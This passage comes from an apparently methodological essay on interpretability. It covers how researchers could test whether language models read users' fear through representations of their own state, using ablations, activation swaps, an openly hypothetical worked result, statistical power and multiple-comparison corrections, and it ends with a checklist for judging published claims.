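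### What researchers can do only with models

Patients with damage limited to the relevant brain areas are rare. For about ten years N.K. was the only known patient with damage confined to the insula and basal ganglia, and results from the next comparable patient conflicted with his. Nobody had tested either man before his injury, so researchers had to compare them with other people.

A model can serve as its own control. The researcher runs it on a set of messages, ablates a direction, runs it on the same messages again, and then restores the model exactly. Suppose the model judges 540 of 600 users correctly before the ablation and 516 after it, with 30 answers changing from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. If the two scores came from separate groups of 600 users, the difference of four percentage points would be about 2.1 standard errors. Because the messages are the same, the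 researcher can compare the number of changes in each direction, and the difference is (30 − 6)/√36, or 4 standard errors.

A researcher can also produce both halves of a double dissociation in one model, whereas a neurologist usually needs two patients, whose brains already differed before they were injured. She can compare any ablation with hundreds of others that match it in rank, energy or location, but a neurologist could not ethically create comparison lesions in patients.

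Running one model on 10,000 messages gives a precise result only about that model, just as testing S.M. for years gave precise results only about S.M. To find out whether the result holds for other models, researchers need to test models with different training. Testing two sizes of model from the same family provides only weak evidence, because both probably learned from much the same text.

### Projecting a damaged model's errors onto stroke patients

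In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) defend the comparison for language rather than emotion. They argue that interpretability lacks an external standard. Researchers can remove 40% of some models' layers without much effect on a popular benchmark, so benchmark scores are weak evidence of what those layers do. Neurologists, by contrast, have learned from brain damage which regions particular language abilities require.

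The researchers used data from patients with aphasia, a loss of language, after strokes in the left hemisphere. The analyses included 214 patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences. They sorted the answers into types, such as semantic errors ("goat" for a sheep) and phonemic errors ("sheeb"). For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted a regression that predicted the extent of damage from a patient's mixture of errors. For patients left out of the fitting, the predictions explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region.

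Next they damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that can process images as well as text. In one layer at a time, they changed a random share of the weights according to

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

where ε is random noise with an average of zero. A weight of 0.50 becomes 0.70 if ε is 0.4, and 0.30 if ε is −0.4. They varied the layer, the share of weights and the strength of the noise, gave the model the same tests as the patients, and classified its errors in the same way.

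The regression converted each of the model's error profiles into a predicted brain lesion. The researchers compared this with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the average lesions of five patients picked at random. The predicted lesion matched the similar patients better in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 conditions for sentence completion. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.073 for picture naming and 0.081 for sentence completion. As in patients, mostly semantic errors were linked to predicted lesions in the brain's ventral language pathway, and mostly phonemic errors to predicted lesions in the dorsal pathway.

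This method is careful because it compares only the errors of two very different systems and doesn't assume that they work alike. Fridriksson and colleagues say that a match doesn't imply a shared mechanism. They also report where the comparison fails. The model made far fewer phonemic errors than patients do, probably because it processes words and word fragments instead of assembling sounds. When heavily damaged, it often gave no answer, but the researchers suspect that a general collapse caused this, not the word-finding problems that silence patients.

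The main result may still reveal less about the model than it appears to. The regression would convert even a randomly generated error profile, such as 60% correct answers, 25% semantic errors and 15% silences, into a predicted lesion. That lesion could then be compared with the average lesion of the five patients with the closest profiles. Since the regression learned from those same patients, the two lesions should usually be more alike than chance, even though no language model was involved. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem for the two pathways, where the anatomical pattern may come from the human data. Comparing the model's profiles with patients picked at random does not address it. Running invented profiles through the same procedure would show how much of the 67% depends on the model.

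Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

The method would be hard to transfer to emotion because it needs hundreds of patients with detailed records of their errors, and there are only a handful of patients with selective deficits in disgust. Even with enough patients, it would compare how people and models misread emotions and would not measure the model's own state.

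### A somatic marker for a small model

Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who can explain why a choice is bad but still make it. In a gambling task, they kept choosing cards that lost money in the long run. Damasio proposed that they lacked somatic markers, the emotional signals that ordinarily steer people away from options that have hurt them before. If he is right, knowledge and emotion contribute separately to a decision. Studies of emotion attribution need to separate these contributions too.

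In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to build such a marker in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. He used a sparse autoencoder to find 310 features that were active on emotional texts but not on neutral ones. While the model read about an experience, he stored a vector of the features that distinguished that experience from others. When a later situation resembled the experience, he added this "echo" to the model's activations.

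In the main experiment, the model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured, and a safe red one. It had only the echo, only a written reminder of the injuries, both, or neither, and made 40 choices in each condition.

| Condition | Glover's human parallel | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Amnesia | 20% |
| Echo only | None in nature | 22% |
| Reminder only | Damasio's patients | 52% |
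| Reminder and echo | Healthy person | 80% |

The echo had no effect on its own but added 28 points when combined with the reminder. This fits Damasio's idea and is more interesting than a vector that simply makes the model say "red". A loss of coherence alone is also unlikely to produce 80% correct choices between two options.

The echo improved the model's choices only when the blue path came first. Gemma tends to choose whichever path comes first, and it also prefers blue. With the blue path first, it chose safely in 10% of cases with the reminder alone and 70% with the reminder and the echo. The totals imply that with the red path first, it chose safely in about 95% of cases with the reminder alone and about 90% with both. The vector may have carried emotional weight that made the reminder affect the choice, or it may have weakened the habit of choosing the first path, so that the reminder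 could have its ordinary effect. A random vector of the same length might also weaken that habit, but Glover reports no such control. At the strength used, about half of the responses also drifted into unrelated stories.

The parallel with patients is also looser than the table suggests. The condition that stands for Damasio's patients is an unmodified model with a written reminder. To imitate the brain damage more closely, an experiment would give the model the reminder and ablate the 310 features while it chooses. The result would resemble what Damasio saw if the model's choices got worse but its explanation of the danger stayed accurate.

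None of this tests how the model reads a user's emotions. In another part of the study, the echo made the model's stories more threatening, but that is a change in its writing. Glover found the features in texts about emotions, so they may represent emotion concepts in general. A single measurement still covers both "what the model felt" and "what the text was about", so it can't distinguish them.

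### Looking for a second measurement

Goldenberg and Gross's June 2026 critique of Sofroniew and colleagues suggests a possible second measurement. Goldenberg and Gross say that emotions serve both to interpret a situation flexibly and to reorganise how a person processes what comes next. Like Zare, they describe fear as a coordinated change in which attention narrows and decisions speed up for the length of an episode. Their view requires neither a body nor conscious feeling. A crowd facing a common danger can qualify, because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up collectively.

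They believe Claude fails on the second function. Its emotion representations alter what it writes, but these researchers see no narrowing of attention and no lasting shift in how it weighs information. By the same standard, persistence would not be enough to make the echo in Glover's experiment an emotion, because the experimenter adds it again at every token.

Goldenberg and Gross treat Claude's fear vector as a concept and not an emotion because it is consistent, unlike human brain activity during emotions. Brain-imaging studies, including a large 2012 meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues, have not found a consistent and specific region for each emotion, and activity varies between instances of the same emotion. Their argument is weaker than it looks because the extraction method averages over many stories, so it yields a single vector however much the individual cases vary. To use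 variability as evidence, a researcher would have to compare the activations for separate episodes before averaging them.

They also attribute the absence of reorganisation to the architecture, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. The number of layers is fixed, but how strongly each token attends to the others depends on the text, so researchers would have to measure whether attention narrows after a threat.

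For example, one administrator could tell the assistant that it will be switched off on Friday, and another could tell it that a printer will be switched off on Friday. Both then ask it to summarize the same long report on office maintenance, and a researcher measures how much attention the model gives to passages about risks and failures. A difference between the two conversations would measure the assistant's state without using its score on the fear direction. The researcher could then ablate a candidate direction for the assistant's own state and see whether that difference and the model's reading of frightened users disappear together.

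This measurement could also change because a conversation about switching off an AI system makes related words in the report more relevant, without any change in how the model treats threats. To check this, a third administrator could announce that a different AI system will be switched off. If the model's attention shifts just as much, the cause is the topic rather than the assistant's own situation.

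## A complete test, worked through with numbers

To tell the four wirings apart, a test has to vary the assistant's situation and the user's emotion independently, intervene on each, and measure both how the assistant reacts to its own situation and how it reads the user. The design below does this. It is a proposal with invented results, because no published study appears to have run such a test as of October 2026.

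Several studies have run parts of this test. Tagliabue and colleagues compared harm to the model with suffering in the user, but did not cross the two. They also removed pain directions from the models, but then measured how the models answered hostile messages, not how they read users' emotions. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, removed and added directions for two kinds of empathy: recognising what someone is going through and sharing their feelings. But the scores measured how empathetic the replies sounded, and a reply can sound empathetic while getting the user's emotion wrong. *From Encoding to Generation* traced users' emotions from the message into the reply without intervening, and names intervention as a step still needed.

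### Conversations that cross two situations

Each conversation contains an administrator's note about the assistant and a message from a user who has a biopsy on Thursday. Each text has two versions, so there are four kinds of conversation.

| Text | Fearful version | Calm version |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's note | "On Friday you will be switched off and the printer will keep running." | "On Friday the printer will be switched off and you will keep running." |
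| User's message | "Last night I did not sleep and did check the leaflet again." | "Last night I did sleep and did not check the leaflet again." |

The two versions of each sentence contain exactly the same words in a different order, so averaging word vectors or counting words cannot distinguish them. Leaving out emotion words would not be enough. *World Properties without World Models* tested the protocol behind the Claude emotion directions, in which stories convey an emotion without naming it, and found that averaged word vectors could still identify the emotion, even on new topics. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest can be full of words that usually appear near "desperate" without using that word. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the best probe picked the right one of ten emotions for 63.6% of texts, while a classifier that only counted words did so for 54.6%.

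The biopsy is also the same in both versions, so the danger to the user doesn't change with her emotion. Volunteers should read both versions to confirm that the user seems frightened in one and calm in the other.

The researcher puts the administrator's note first in half the conversations and the user's message first in the other half. For extraction, she takes half the readings just before the assistant speaks and half just before the user does. Punctuation and formatting also have to match between versions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, at least 52% of the 171 emotion directions peaked on structural tokens that don't express a concept. A stray line break in one version could therefore be mistaken for an emotion.

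### Extracting the two components

She divides the conversations into separate sets for extracting the components, choosing the layer and running the final test. If m is the average activation for one kind of conversation, the components are

own-state = ½[m(threatened, afraid) − m(safe, afraid)] + ½[m(threatened, calm) − m(safe, calm)]

user-state = ½[m(threatened, afraid) − m(threatened, calm)] + ½[m(safe, afraid) − m(safe, calm)]

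The sets need different topics and different signs of fear. If users showed fear through sleeplessness in every set, the user-state component would partly represent not sleeping. Removing that component would also remove evidence the model needs to recognize fear, so attribution would get worse even in the by-product wiring.

The model may represent only the fear of whoever speaks next, as the pain results suggest for pain. A threatened assistant would then score high before its own turn and low before the user's, and the two scores would roughly cancel in the average. If the own-state component is no longer than one computed after shuffling the "threatened" and "safe" labels, she has found no own-state representation to test, and the experiment ends here.

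She should report how much the two components overlap but not remove the overlap, because in the own-state wiring a frightened user also shifts the assistant's own state.

### Four measures

After each conversation, she asks four questions in separate copies, so that one answer can't influence another.

To report the user's emotion, the model reads two more messages and chooses the one whose writer's emotion is closer to the user's. It answers A or B, which limits the bias towards saying "afraid".

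To test the assistant's own reaction, we give the model a report on office maintenance and let it choose whether to summarise a passage about failures or one about routine work first. Choosing failures when threatened and routine work when safe counts as a match. The model has to match more often than chance before any intervention; otherwise there is no reaction to remove. Tagliabue and colleagues removed pain directions from 25 models and gave them 100 hostile conversations. In 24 models the replies hardly changed, but those models had shown no distress beforehand, mostly agreeing with the user or reciting that AI has no feelings. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which started treating hostility as a joke in up to 26 of 100 replies, compared with none before.

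The non-emotional question asks about the evidence itself, such as whether the user slept, or about whose biopsy it is. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) shows why this question is needed. It removed subnetworks it had linked to reasoning about other minds, and performance fell on tasks that require such reasoning. But performance fell by a similar amount on entity tracking, which means keeping track of people and things in a text. Without the entity-tracking test, the result would have looked like a specific loss of social understanding.

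The last measure is accuracy on general two-option questions that have nothing to do with the conversation.

### Interventions and predictions

The researcher removes each component in turn and checks that the activation's score along it falls to zero. Some methods Tagliabue and colleagues tried lowered the score by only about 40%. For comparison, she also removes a random subspace and a subspace built from non-emotional differences between the same conversations, such as whether the biopsy is for the user or her sister. She makes each comparison subspace large enough to match the components' energy.

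She also swaps components between conversations. She takes the own-state component from a conversation containing a threat and puts it into a safe one, making the change only on the administrator's note. Separately, she takes the user-state component from a frightened user's message and puts it into a calm user's message.

The own-state swap needs a control, because any fear in a conversation might make everyone in it seem more frightened. She writes versions of the note with "the other assistant" in place of "you" and makes the same swap in those. This is the bystander swap in the table.

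| Wiring | Remove own-state component | Remove user-state component | Swap own-state component | Swap user-state component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-state | Both the user's emotion and own reaction get worse | Both get worse | User seems more frightened than in the bystander swap | User seems more frightened |
| Shared concept | Both get worse | Both get worse | Same as the bystander swap | User seems more frightened |
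| Separate | Only own reaction gets worse | Only the user's emotion gets worse | No change in how the user seems | User seems more frightened |
| By-product | User's emotion unchanged | User's emotion unchanged | No change in how the user seems | No change |

All four wirings predict little change in the non-emotional question and the general questions. The by-product wiring makes no prediction about the assistant's own reaction.

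The own-state swap can distinguish the own-state wiring from the shared-concept wiring because it changes only the fear attached to the assistant. The removals can't, because both wirings predict a paired deficit.

### A worked result

Suppose the final test uses 600 conversations, 150 of each kind, and gives these accuracies. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Removed | User's emotion | Own reaction | Non-emotional fact | General questions |
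|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 81% | 92% |
| Random subspace | 80% | 69% | 81% | 92% |
| Data-derived subspace | 78% | 68% | 79% | 91% |
| Own-state component | 69% | 58% | 78% | 91% |
| User-state component | 65% | 60% | 78% | 91% |

The data-derived subspace is the stricter comparison. Removing the own-state component lowers the score on the user's emotion by 9 points more than removing this subspace does, and the score on the assistant's own reaction by 10 points more. For the user-state component, the extra drops are 13 points on the user's emotion and 8 on the assistant's own reaction.

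The by-product wiring can't be the whole explanation. Removing the user-state component lowers the model's score by 13 points on questions about the user's emotion, but by only 1 point on questions about facts, such as whether she slept. The emotion score is still 15 points above chance, so the model may reach some of its answers directly from the evidence.

The interaction contrast tests whether the two removals have different patterns of effects:

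(13 − 8) − (9 − 10) = 6 points

If the model represented the user's and the assistant's emotions entirely separately, the 8- and 9-point losses should both be close to zero, and the contrast would be about 13 + 10 = 23 points. The observed contrast is about a quarter of that. The own-reaction task starts closer to chance, so its accuracy has less room to fall, but expressing each loss as a share of above-chance accuracy also gives about a quarter.

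A large contrast alone would not have established separate representations. If the own-state component affected only the assistant's reaction and the user-state component affected nothing, the contrast would still be 10 points, but there would be no evidence that the model uses an emotion representation to read the user. So the four losses have to be reported as well. *On Emergent Social World Models* uses a regression with the same kind of interaction to estimate whether an ablation's effect depends on the task, while allowing for differences in model type and size.

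After the removals, the own-state and shared-concept wirings both remain possible. A researcher who stopped here could truthfully report that removing a representation of the assistant's own situation made the model worse at reading users, and many readers would conclude that the model uses its own state to read users.

She can use the swaps to decide between them. Suppose she runs the swaps on 600 more conversations. The assistant is safe in all of these conversations, and the user is frightened in half.

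| Swap | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-state | Assistant chooses the passage about failures | 30% | 66% |
| Own-state | User judged frightened | 50% | 53% |
| Bystander | User judged frightened | 50% | 52% |
| User-state | Calm user judged frightened | 20% | 56% |

A real threat changes the assistant's choice by 40 points, and the own-state swap produces 36 of them, so the swap works. But it makes users seem only 3 points more frightened, and 2 of those points also appear when the threatened system is another assistant. The user-state swap changes judgements of calm users by 36 points.

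This result favours the shared-concept wiring. The model seems to recognise users' fear mostly through a concept of fear that it also applies to itself, without using its own state. The 6-point interaction suggests that it may also have a representation specific to either the user or the model.

### How many conversations are enough

At 80% accuracy on 600 conversations, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/600), or 1.6 points. If two accuracies came from different sets of conversations, the standard error of their difference would be 1.6 × √2, or 2.3 points. A real loss of 2 points would be smaller than this standard error. To detect the loss 80% of the time, the researcher would need about 6,300 conversations in each condition.

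She should therefore use the same conversations with and without the intervention and count the answers that change. This pairing helps most when the intervention changes few answers. A loss of 2 points is a net loss of 12 answers. If 18 answers go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the difference is (18 − 6)/√24, or 2.4 standard errors. But if 56 go from right to wrong and 44 from wrong to right, the same loss is only 12/√100, or 1.2 standard errors.

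Khan and colleagues benefited from this. Using 600 tweets, they estimated that removing the raw emotion subspace in the larger model caused an excess loss of 1.10 points (95% interval 0.22 to 2.05). That implies a standard error of about 0.5 points, although averaging over 50 random subspaces also reduced the noise.

The same calculation applies to the interaction. The data-derived comparison cancels out, so only the answers that differ between the two removals matter. If 84 answers about the user's emotion and 90 about the assistant's own reactions differ, the standard errors are about 1.5 and 1.6 points. Assuming the two sets of changes are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.2 points. It is 2.7 standard errors from zero but nearly 8 from the 23 points expected if the representations were separate. Someone who reported only the p-value could present the interaction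 as evidence for two systems.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Four removals and four measures give 16 comparisons with the intact model. If no removal had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by 16. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by 16, the next smallest by 15 and so on, stopping when the result is no longer below 0.05. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real effects.

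The choice can matter in borderline cases. Khan and colleagues used Holm's method and reported a p-value of 0.042 for the raw subspace in the larger model. It was the third smallest of eight, so the method had multiplied it by 6, from about 0.007. Multiplying by 8 instead gives 0.056. I wouldn't rest a conclusion about emotion attribution on a result that depends on this choice.

Jisun used the Benjamini-Hochberg method for 54 comparisons, and 7 remained significant, all from adding the direction for sharing feelings. This method limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, so it is reasonable for a broad search. For the final conclusion, the researcher should name a few decisive comparisons in advance and use Holm's method on those. No correction can account for layers or prompts that she tried and didn't report.

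### Showing that there is no dependence

To reject the own-state wiring, the researcher has to show that the assistant's own state makes no important difference to how it reads users. A non-significant result isn't enough, because an estimated effect of 1 point with an interval from −4 to 6 is consistent both with no effect and with one large enough to matter.

She needs a margin, the largest effect she would call negligible. Here it could be 3 points, less than a tenth of the effect of the user-state swap. She then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3, which is equivalent to testing each limit at the 5% level.

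In the worked result, the own-state swap made users seem 1 point more frightened than the bystander swap did. Suppose the two swaps gave different answers in 30 of the 600 conversations, 18 in one direction and 12 in the other. The standard error is then 0.9 points, and the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, which is within the margin. With 300 conversations and the same percentages, the interval would run from −1.1 to 3.1, and the result would be inconclusive.

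She has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, she could look at the second interval, decide that 3.5 points is also negligible, and claim to have shown that there is no dependence.

The measure must also be able to detect an effect of that size. Jisun checked this with 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. The classifier that scored understanding didn't reliably separate them (p = 0.16), so Jisun calls the effect of adding the recognition direction unmeasurable rather than zero. This is the right conclusion, but 16 pairs are also too few to show that the classifier is insensitive, because they reliably reveal only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference was 0.38.

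For emotion attribution, the user-state swap is a check of this kind. If it hadn't changed how frightened the model judged users to be, we couldn't have concluded anything from the small effect of the own-state swap.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions can be used to check a claim that a model reads users' emotions through its own emotion representations. They are listed roughly in order of how often a failure would overturn the claim.

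1. Did the researchers measure what the model takes the user to feel? If they measured only the tone of its replies, its descriptions of itself or the accuracy of a probe, the claim has no direct support.
2. Did they vary the assistant's situation independently of the user's emotion, and rule out a representation of whoever speaks next? Without this, "own" may mean no more than "stored in the model".
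3. Could the result distinguish an own state from a shared concept of fear? Ablation usually can't, even when every other part of the study is sound.
4. Could the model still report the facts that reveal the user's emotion? If not, it may have lost the evidence or the thread of the conversation.
5. Was the effect larger than that of removing an equally disruptive subspace derived from the same data? Random subspaces alone are too easy to beat.
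6. If the claim is that there is no dependence, did the measure detect a known effect, and did the researchers fix a margin in advance? This question overturns only negative claims, but it overturns most of them.
7. Did they use the same items in every condition, correct for all the comparisons they made, and test on data they hadn't used to choose the direction or layer? Failures here mostly overturn small effects, and a loss of 13 points would probably survive them.
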